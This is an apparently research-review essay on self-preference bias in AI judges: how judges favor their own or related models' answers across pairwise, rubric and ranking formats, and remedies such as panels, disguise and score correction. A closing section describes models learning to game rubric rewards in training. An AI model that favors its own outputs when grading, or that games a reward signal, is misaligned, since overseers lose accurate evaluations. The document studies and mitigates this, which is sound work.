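Bias here was measured by how often a judge gave a win or a tie to an answer that should have lost. Pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference than the other formats, while rubric grading and direct assessment produced about the same amount. On individual criteria, judges showed slightly more bias when each criterion was sent in a separate request than when the whole list was sent in one, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse.

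The judges saw the same criteria in every format, so the experiment can't show what the criteria contribute. But even with objective criteria, judges still favored their own answers in pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge recognizes its own answer more easily when another model's answer is next to it.

A rubric could still be much better than a loosely defined score such as 6 out of 10, even though rubric grading and direct assessment tied here. Direct assessment usually means that kind of score, but in this comparison the judge counted criteria, which is close to rubric grading. The lists of criteria were also very short. IFEval has 834 instructions spread over 541 prompts, so at least 248 of the prompts contain only one. On those prompts, the judge answers yes or no in the two rubric formats and "1/1" or "0/1" in direct assessment, so a large difference in results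 would have been surprising. The small difference between the two rubric formats is also weak evidence about HealthBench, where a typical list has eleven criteria.

The comparison also leaves out GPT-5, the judge with the most self-preference, and the two Claude models. To save money, the researchers ran these three only with separate requests. In that format, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.66, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.35. The ratios for the nine judges in the comparison ranged from 1.01 to 1.20, and only those of Gemma 27B and Llama Maverick were clearly above 1.

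This measure counts false ties and false wins equally, so it may miss a practical advantage of rubric grading. When judges used separate requests, 88 to 98 percent of the mistakes in their own favor only turned a loss into a tie. A false pass usually ties a failing answer with a rival that followed every instruction, and the judge would also have to fail the rival on something to put the failing answer ahead. In pairwise comparison, one biased choice is enough to turn a loss into a win.

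### Ranking with and without five criteria

In the main experiment by Ansari and colleagues, judges scored eight answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking them. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. For a random 100 of the 620 questions, the same judges also ranked the same answers on overall quality, with no criteria in the prompt. Without the criteria, the bias was 1.26 places (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.36), and seven of the eight judges clearly favored their own answers.

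This is a fairly precise negative result. If we treat the two samples as independent, the intervals imply that the criteria reduced the bias by at most about 0.15 places, or 12 percent. The criteria also changed the rankings little. Judges' rankings with and without them matched on which of two answers was better 91.5 percent of the time, and on the best answer 87.1 percent of the time. The remaining differences may have nothing to do with the criteria, because the researchers ran each condition only once and a judge's rankings might vary about as much between two runs of the same condition.

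Ansari and colleagues go too far when they conclude, partly from this result, that rubric design "is not an effective tool for controlling self-preference." Their prompt included a rubric, but the grading was still holistic. They told judges to rank by "overall clinical judgment" and said that the ranking didn't have to follow the scores, so a judge could score every answer fairly and still rank its own first.

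The criteria are also very general. "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?" leaves about as much room for favoritism as asking how good the response is. Quinn's teachers stopped favoring one name when a specific question replaced a vague one, but these judges got five vague questions. The experiment is good evidence that adding general criteria to a prompt and then asking for an overall ranking doesn't help. It doesn't test specific criteria or a score that has to follow from them.

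### Uniform ranks and mixed scores

The scores that the judges gave on the five criteria look much less biased than their rankings.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
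| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

A raw score reflects how harsh the judge is with everyone as well as any self-preference, so the right-hand column doesn't establish that rubric scores are fair on average. AI judges vary widely in harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded the same 977 essays by Brazilian students. Their scores all correlated with human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. On a five-point scale, that gap would be about 1.1 points, enough to hide half a point of self-preference.

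Averaging the score bias over all eight judges cancels out differences in how harshly they grade. A harsh judge lowers its own bias, but it also lowers the average score that the other seven models get from outside judges, which raises their biases by the same total. The average bias is +0.17 points, so the scores contain self-preference.

Across the eight models, one place in the average ranking corresponds to 0.20 to 0.26 points, so the bias in the scores is worth about 0.65 to 0.85 places, compared with 1.22 in the rankings. Allowing for the slight exaggeration in rank-based figures, the scores seem to show perhaps two-thirds as much self-preference as the rankings that the same judges produced moments later. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the judges differ only in average harshness and not in how widely they spread their scores.

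Ansari and colleagues could check this with their existing data by ranking the answers by total score and recalculating the bias. If the calculated rankings were less biased than the free ones, a formula would have helped even with these broad criteria.

For Claude Opus 5, the score bias is probably more accurate than the rank bias. The panel as a whole judged Opus's answers the best and placed them first in 69 percent of all rankings. But GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of rivals', which is possible only if it put them ahead of Opus's on more than half of the questions. Each time, this lowered the rank Opus received from other judges and made Opus look more biased. Terra's ranking doesn't affect Opus's score bias, which is close to zero.

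### Comparing answers on five dimensions

Yang and colleagues tested their remedy on the four judges, out of twenty, with the highest self-preference: LongCat-Flash-Chat (0.307), DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.226), Gemma 3 12B (0.181) and Gemma 3 27B (0.152). The judges again compared pairs of equally good answers, but this time they had to decide which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making an overall choice. The bias fell in all four judges, by 31.5 percent on average. Prompting for a written explanation before the choice didn't work as well, and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

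Most of the improvement came from one judge, LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent to about 0.09. If the 31.5 percent figure is the average of the four judges' reductions, the other three judges' bias fell by about 19 percent on average. If it is the reduction in the four judges' average bias, as one sentence of the paper describes it, the other three judges' bias fell by only about 10 percent.

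The four judges were chosen because they were the most biased, and a judge may get an extreme result partly by chance. Their bias would therefore tend to fall on a second test whatever the prompt said, an effect called regression to the mean. Here the effect is tiny. The twenty judges' biases have a standard deviation of about 0.14 and a typical sampling error of about 0.022, so chance accounts for only 2 or 3 percent of the variance. We would expect the average bias of the top four to fall by about 2 percent on a fresh sample. Yang and colleagues also reused the same pairs and a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, which reduces the effect of chance further.

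It's less clear whether the new prompt would work on other judges. Fourteen of the twenty judges exceeded the researchers' threshold for large bias, six of them because they favored other models' answers, but the paper reports the prompt's effect on only four. We don't know whether the prompt would move Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.23 closer to zero or further away. One of the four judges tested with the prompt, Gemma 3 12B, also failed the researchers' competence test, getting 78 percent of the easy pairs right instead of the required 80.

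The paper is unclear about how the judges graded answers before the remedy. Its methods section says they scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the five dimensions, but it also refers to a prompt that shows two answers and asks for a single letter. The researchers measured the starting figures with that prompt, so the baseline was almost certainly a plain pairwise comparison. If the judges had started with separate scores, the study would suggest that switching to pairwise comparison reduces bias, which is the opposite of what Pombal and colleagues found. On the more likely reading, Yang and colleagues improved the format that had done worst in the other study.

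The remedy has a similar problem. According to the methods section, the winner is the answer that the judge prefers on most of the five dimensions. However, the prompt asks for a final decision "based on overall quality" and forbids any output except one letter. The judge's five choices cannot be counted because it never writes them down, and a model that goes straight to its final letter may not have made them at all. The experiment therefore tested the effect of mentioning five dimensions before an overall choice.

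A judge can also get a lower bias score by becoming less consistent. Suppose the longer prompt made a third of LongCat's consistent verdicts depend on the order of the answers. The share of equal pairs in which it picks its own answer both times would fall from 0.741 to 0.494, and the baseline share from 0.434 to 0.289. The bias would fall by a third, to 0.205, even though the judge was no fairer. Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still recognize clearly better answers, but that check doesn't measure how consistent they were on close pairs. Publishing both shares under the new prompt would show whether lower consistency explains the drop in bias.

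### Do judges really score each criterion separately?

A rubric can do little to make a judge fairer if every criterion score reflects the same overall impression. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested for this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single response, each of four judges compared an answer with one from a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93.

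Correlations this high suggest a halo effect, especially between criteria as different as conciseness and completeness. They don't prove one, because good answers tend to be good in several ways.

The researchers also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the criterion scores. They fitted a formula to predict the verdict from the five scores, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and products of the scores added. The table shows how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained.

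| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate, because the prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand, and a formula with fixed weights would miss those adjustments. The researchers also added noise by recording "no preference" when they couldn't extract a verdict from a response. But varying weights can hardly explain the figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose verdicts were only very weakly related to its own scores. These judges are older and mostly small, so newer ones may do better.

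This is a good reason to be wary of any experiment, such as Ansari and colleagues', that asks the judge to score each criterion and then lets it decide the overall result freely. If the overall result doesn't follow from the criteria, better criteria won't necessarily improve it.

Sunkavalli measured the halo effect while controlling for essay quality. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the criterion's difficulty. He then checked whether the prediction errors were correlated across criteria. If a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted, the judge's general impression of the essay is probably affecting both scores. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored on five criteria, the average correlation between these errors was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from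 0.15 to 0.49.

The halo effect doesn't seem to be worse in AI judges than in trained human graders. On two sets of English essays, the median AI judge had correlations of 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison of AI judges on the Brazilian essays with human graders on the English ones had suggested that the AI judges were worse. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the human graders' figures changed a great deal depending on whether he fitted the model to their scores alone or included the AI judges' scores.

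Asking about each criterion in a separate request helped. Across six of the cheaper judges, it lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses separate requests in its main tests. Separate requests may affect models' scores more than their ranking. When Feuer and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking stayed the same.

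Separate requests can reduce the halo effect, as they did here, and still slightly increase self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues found. A halo effect makes a judge's mistakes on different criteria correlate, while self-preference makes them favor the judge's own answer, which can happen as easily in ten separate requests as in one. The essays couldn't reveal self-preference because students had written all of them.

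### When a rubric only makes a judge stricter

More detailed instructions can also change a judge's grades without making it fairer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged whether the answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. Switching judges could change leniency by up to 56.1 points.

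Vaugrante and Hagendorff's result shows how comparing a judge's grades with and without a rubric could mislead, though they didn't measure self-preference. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of other models', and a detailed rubric lowers those rates to 15 and 10 percent. The judge then inflates its own score half as much, but it is still one and a half times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as other models'. A researcher who tested only the judge's grading of its own answers would see the improvement but not the remaining favoritism.

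### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Judges would grade each answer by itself, to avoid the known problems of pairwise comparison, and each judge would grade the same answers under four conditions.

| Condition | Criteria in the prompt | What the judge produces | Who decides the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | An overall score | The judge |
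| B | A specific list | An overall score | The judge |
| C | The same list | A verdict on each criterion, then an overall score | The judge |
| D | The same list | A verdict on each criterion | A formula |

A fall in self-preference from A to B would show that the wording of the criteria helps. A fall from B to C would show the effect of separate verdicts, and a fall from C to D would show the effect of no longer letting the judge set the total. Repeating B, C and D with broad criteria like "clinical utility" would show how much depends on the criteria being specific.

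The answers also need known faults. Physicians could add the same dangerous sentence to two answers to the warfarin question, one written by the judge and one by another model. A third, unedited answer would serve as the rival. A fair judge should score its own damaged answer below the rival as often as it does the other model's. This is the stand-in method of Roytburg and colleagues, except that the researchers know what is wrong with each answer. If physicians confirmed that the rival was sound, the researchers wouldn't need a panel of models to decide which answer should lose.

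The two answers might still differ in quality apart from the added sentence, so every model that writes answers should also act as a judge. Each damaged answer would then be one judge's own answer and another judge's stand-in, and differences in quality would largely cancel out in the average across judges.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a judge without a rubric gave its own damaged answer a win or a tie 40 percent of the time and the stand-in 30 percent of the time, and the rubric halved that gap, researchers would need about 2,800 questions per judge to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect). That figure assumes all the verdicts are independent. A judge's verdicts on the same question would probably tend to agree across conditions, which would reduce the number needed. HealthBench has enough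 questions, with 5,000 conversations. Adding the errors would take much more work, although a model from an unrelated developer could draft them for physicians to check.

The researchers should also run each condition at least twice. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a change came from the rubric or from the judge's ordinary inconsistency, as with the rankings that Ansari and colleagues collected.

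## What makes a judge favor its own answers, and what changing the judge achieves

The remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. If a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them, disguising the text should help. If it favors text that it can easily predict, it should also favor answers from similar models. If the judge and generator make the same errors or apply the same standards for a good answer, rewording the answer without changing its meaning won't help much, and the developer needs a different judge. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a model's own answer usually fits all of them.

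### Does the judge recognize its own writing?

Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges with publicly available weights whether they had written each answer. On the software tests, the judges' false-pass ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. On HealthBench the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on the formatting instructions the difference was within the margin of error.

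This is consistent with recognition causing favoritism, but a judge may instead claim a program as its own because the program looks right to it, and then pass it for the same reason. The figures also pool nine judges, so those that claim authorship most often may just be the ones with the most self-preference.

A better test changes what the judge is told about the author but keeps the answer the same. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material that has no writing style. Ten recent models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 on criteria such as originality and coherence.

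Without labels, most judges scored their own selections higher, mostly because some models chose better than others. Adjusted for quality and strictness, the average bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06), excluding two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. Including them raised the bonus to 0.18 points, but it wasn't significant in an analysis that let the bias differ between judges.

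Then the researchers labeled selections as "your own" or as the work of "another language model," sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores with it. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the label added 0.2 points to the overall score on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. So telling a judge that the work is its own is enough to produce favoritism. These tests don't show whether judges recognize their own work in ordinary grading, where nothing is labeled.

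Ansari and colleagues got a different result with real names. They repeated their medical ranking on 200 questions with each answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (a change of −0.094, with an interval from −0.148 to −0.040). Only Claude Opus 5's drop was still significant after a correction for testing eight judges.

They conclude that judges respond mainly to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. That may be right, but the name would also add no information if the judge had already recognized its answer. A model may also not know that it is "GPT-5.6 Terra," whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from judges made by several developers.

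Hiding names is still sensible because it has no downside, but it removes very little of the bias. It is probably more important not to tell a judge that it wrote the answer, an easy mistake to make when a model reviews its own draft.

### Changing the words

If judges recognize their own answers by the wording, small changes to it should reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, and they looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

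The table shows four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Picks the rival's correct answer: before | After | Recognizes its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The swaps helped every judge in the table, but they don't support the recognition explanation as strongly as Mahbub and Feng suggest. Mistral Small improved the most, even though it had hardly ever recognized its own answers before the swaps. An unexpected synonym also makes a text less predictable, which could produce the same improvement.

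The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the swaps affected judges more when made in their own answers than in other models'. But a judge that favors its own answers less will also reject them more often when they are right. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3, which was especially bad at spotting its own mistakes, lost 2.8 percentage points.

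Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words. Although both answers now had the judge's style, its bias increased rather than falling further, and so did its recognition of its own answers. They attribute this to the judge going by which answer it agrees with once the wording is similar. But a judge may also weaken an argument when it paraphrases one it disagrees with.

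In another test, the judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger models then chose the correct option more often. Mahbub and Feng interpret this as the judges preferring their own writing. It could also be that the stronger models wrote better arguments for the correct answers than their rivals had.

Disguising an answer takes only one extra request, but these tests used only pairwise comparison. In rubric grading, swapping in synonyms is unlikely to change whether an answer mentions acetaminophen, so disguise would matter mostly for criteria about tone or clarity.

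### Does the judge prefer predictable text?

A language model gives a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how unexpected a whole text is to the model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gives every token 0.25. Models usually assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other models' text.

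*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed that the real cause of self-preference is a preference for low-perplexity text, meaning text that is more predictable to the judge. It compared judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the rival's. Four of six other judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and most judges did so to a similar degree whether or not they had written the answer.

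Those were small, early models, and the researchers couldn't test GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities. People also somewhat favored the more predictable answers, perhaps because fluent answers are often better, so a judge that prefers predictable text isn't always wrong.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability explains the bias on rubrics by comparing answers with similar perplexity. If it explained all of the bias, the ratio should fall to 1. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 on the software tests (interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on the formatting instructions. So predictability doesn't fully explain the bias on code. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to be informative, and GPT-5 and the Claude models are missing from this comparison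 as well.

Length explains self-preference even less consistently. On the software tests, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, but longer programs probably solve harder problems and contain bugs that are harder to find. On HealthBench, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places. But judges favored themselves less on their longer answers to medical questions and more in longer simulated consultations. Judges seem to reward length in general, which is a different problem from self-preference.

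### Favoritism toward related models

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may assign high probability to each other's text and make the same mistakes. If either tendency explains self-preference, we would expect a judge to also favor answers from its developer's other models.

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (interval 1.23 to 1.31). Half of those rankings are of the judge's own answers, so the researchers say that this figure can't separate family preference from self-preference. But together with their self-preference figure of 1.22 places, it can give a rough answer. Let $S$ be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let $R$ be the same for its relative's answer. One of the seven outside judges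 behind the 1.22 figure is a relative, so

$$S - \frac{R}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{S + R}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives $S \approx 1.39$ and $R \approx 1.16$, so on average judges favored their relative's answer more than four-fifths as much as their own. Recognition is unlikely to explain this unless judges mistake their relatives' writing for their own. It also means using one OpenAI model to grade another would remove little of the bias. However, the average could hide large differences, since the study has only four families with two models each.

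Results are more mixed with rubric grading. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 1.37 times as likely to wrongly pass failures by its relative GPT-oss-120B as failures by unrelated models. The two Llama judges and the two Claude judges were stricter with their relatives, with ratios from 0.72 to 0.91.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference without any judge grading its own answers. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. How much a judge preferred its own family's answers to the others mostly reflected their quality, with a correlation of 0.95, so the researchers kept the answers the same and compared the judges:

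$$\text{FPS}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

$P(j,f)$ is the share of comparisons that judge family $j$ awards to family $f$, with ties counting as half. Yi had the weakest answers, and the other judges gave them 42.1 percent of the wins. Yi's own judge gave them 49.7 percent, a family preference of 7.6 points even though the share is below half. The preference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. These figures may understate the preference, because a comparison counted as a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 55.4 percent of pairs. Replacing the usual rubric prompt with a neutral one lowered the average preference only from 6.7 points to 6.3.

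Judges seem to favor answers from related models partly because they find those answers more predictable. They gave the tokens in related models' answers a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for unrelated models' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61 percent. They note that this doesn't prove causation, since something else about related models' answers could make them both predictable and appealing. Testing for causation would require changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. The models studied were also older, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

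Models from different developers can still be related, because many developers train their models on text from another company's model, and the trained model can pick up that model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor such "student" models in three situations: when the judge wrote the training data, when the judge and the model that wrote it are related by inheritance (for example, one was built from the other), and when those two belong to the same model family. The paper calls this preference leakage and describes it as harder to detect than other judge biases. A benchmark's judge may appear independent and still favor a model trained on the judge's text, and developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

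### When a model writes the rubric

Developers increasingly have models write rubrics, which could introduce favoritism before any grading starts. A model asked for criteria on the warfarin question might list what it would put in its own answer. If it always suggests acetaminophen but rarely explains the warning signs of bleeding, its rubric may give points for acetaminophen and leave out the warning signs. Its answers would then earn more points even if an unrelated judge graded every criterion correctly.

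No published study seems to have tested this directly. The HealthBench experiments couldn't test it because physicians wrote the criteria. The false-pass ratio wouldn't detect it either, since it measures only mistakes in applying the given criteria.

The experiment would be fairly simple. Several models would each write a rubric for the same questions, and an unrelated judge would grade every model's answers with every rubric. Researchers could then make the same comparison as Awuni and colleagues, with rubric writers in place of judges. If, after adjusting for how strict each rubric is, a model's answers score 70 under its own rubric and average 64 under the others, its rubric favors it by 6 points. Until someone runs this test, it seems wise not to let a model that is being evaluated write the rubric.

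### Judges from another family, and more reasoning

The simplest change is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. This costs no more than using any other single judge, but it can reduce accuracy. On the software tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed about 2 percent of unrelated models' failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed about 17 percent. A developer who switched from GPT-5 to Sonnet to avoid GPT-5's favoritism would get many more false passes overall.

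More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on the formatting instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84 percent at the default setting to 92 percent at the others, but its false-pass ratio also rose, from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71. Reasoning probably removed more of Sonnet's mistakes about other models' answers than about its own.

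### Panels of judges

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge with a jury of models from different families, and this is now a common recommendation. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges on rubrics. The table shows the results on the software tests. The last two columns give the false-pass ratios for each panel member's own programs, first when that member judges alone and then when the panel votes.

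| Panel member | Tests its programs pass | Judging alone | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's excess but was still about four times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On the formatting instructions, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, though none of the five changes there was statistically significant.

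The remaining factor of four is probably not all favoritism. GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so at least two other judges must miss a failure before the panel passes it. The panel's ratios also roughly follow the quality of the programs. They are lowest for the two weakest models and highest for GPT-5, as we would expect if strong models' bugs were harder to find. The judges also tended to miss the same failures, which limits how many errors voting can correct.

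It isn't clear which judges a panel should include. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate judges matter most for reducing the bias, but their regression doesn't show this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote, and that average was higher for panels with more accurate members.

Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge its own answers. If each model on a panel abstains from grading its own answers, different models' answers are graded by slightly different panels. If GPT-5 were the strictest judge, for example, its answers would have an advantage because they would be the only ones it didn't grade. A panel made up only of models that aren't being evaluated avoids this problem, if enough good judges remain.

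The main drawback of a panel is its cost. Grading one model on HealthBench's 48,562 criteria with five judges takes more than 240,000 verdicts. A developer could first run the panel on a sample, then use it on the full set only if it changes the ranking there.

### Correcting the scores or the judge

A statistical correction tries to get some of a panel's benefit from a single judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, started with Elo ratings, which chess players use. After each comparison, model $i$'s rating changes as follows:

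$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust $r$ and $K$ for each comparison. Its inputs include how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have given, so it can give less weight to a win that may reflect favoritism. The network learned from the average ratings of ten judges, without any human votes.

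They then tested the correction on 100 new prompts with human ratings. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21 percent below the other judges' average to 56 percent above it. Afterward, the range was from 15 percent below to 4 percent above. Some of that improvement is expected, because the network learned to bring judges closer to the average. Human ratings are a better check, and the judges' average correlation with them rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The plain average of all ten judges' ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89.

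The correction therefore gives up some accuracy to save money. Training requires all ten judges, but afterward a developer can use just one, which must also write its own answer to each prompt. When the researchers removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. So closer agreement among judges doesn't mean they are more accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference most judges share, such as one for long answers, would remain after the correction or even grow stronger. They tested the correction only on pairwise comparisons, so nobody knows how well it would work with rubrics.

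Activation steering changes the judge itself. Researchers find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a behavior, then add or subtract it while the model runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg et al., 2025) used this against self-preference. According to Mahbub and Feng, the steering also reversed roughly half of the decisions in which the judge had correctly favored its own answers. They print the underlying rates as 0.47 and 0.93 percent, but the figures make sense only as proportions. If Mahbub and Feng are right, the steered judge rejects its own answers too readily, including many good ones. Steering adds little computation to each verdict, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

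## Training experiments in which models learn to game a rubric

When a judge wrongly passes a criterion on a benchmark, one score comes out too high, but when its scores are used to train a model, the same mistake also makes the model more likely to write that kind of answer again. An error rate that is tolerable for grading can therefore do much more damage in training.

### How a rubric score becomes a reward

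In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. For math problems, the reward can depend on whether the final answer is right. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores instead, so that they could train on questions without a single right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question, working from a reference answer.

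One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why the first dose should only partly correct the acidosis, and 3 for showing the calculation.

At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to a question without seeing the rubric. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria met, much like a HealthBench score.

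The training algorithm, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

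A verifier that inflates the scores of all 16 answers by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the inflation. But *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that a single false pass can change which answers training encourages. The table shows this with the invented warfarin rubric and four answers instead of 16. The first answer is the reply that ends by presenting 400 mg of ibuprofen as fine. In the last two columns, the verifier makes one mistake by accepting "usual first choice" as advice to ask a doctor, which is worth 7 points.

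| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one false pass | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding, suggests acetaminophen, presents a dose of ibuprofen as safe | 0.40 | −1.37 | 0.68 | +0.65 |
| Warns of bleeding, in plain language | 0.52 | −0.34 | 0.52 | −1.43 |
| Warns of bleeding and suggests acetaminophen, in technical language | 0.60 | +0.34 | 0.60 | −0.39 |
| Warns of bleeding and suggests acetaminophen, in plain language | 0.72 | +1.37 | 0.72 | +1.17 |

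Because of that one mistake, training encourages the dangerous reply and discourages two safe ones.

Rubric rewards seem to teach models something useful. Gunjal and colleagues report HealthBench scores up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than with rewards from a judge that had no rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have done well. The 7 percent advantage they found on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, is better evidence because the questions are multiple-choice and a judge's preferences hardly affect the score.

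### Why training finds errors that grading misses

A benchmark tests a judge on the answers that models already write, but training moves a model's answers toward whatever the verifier rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

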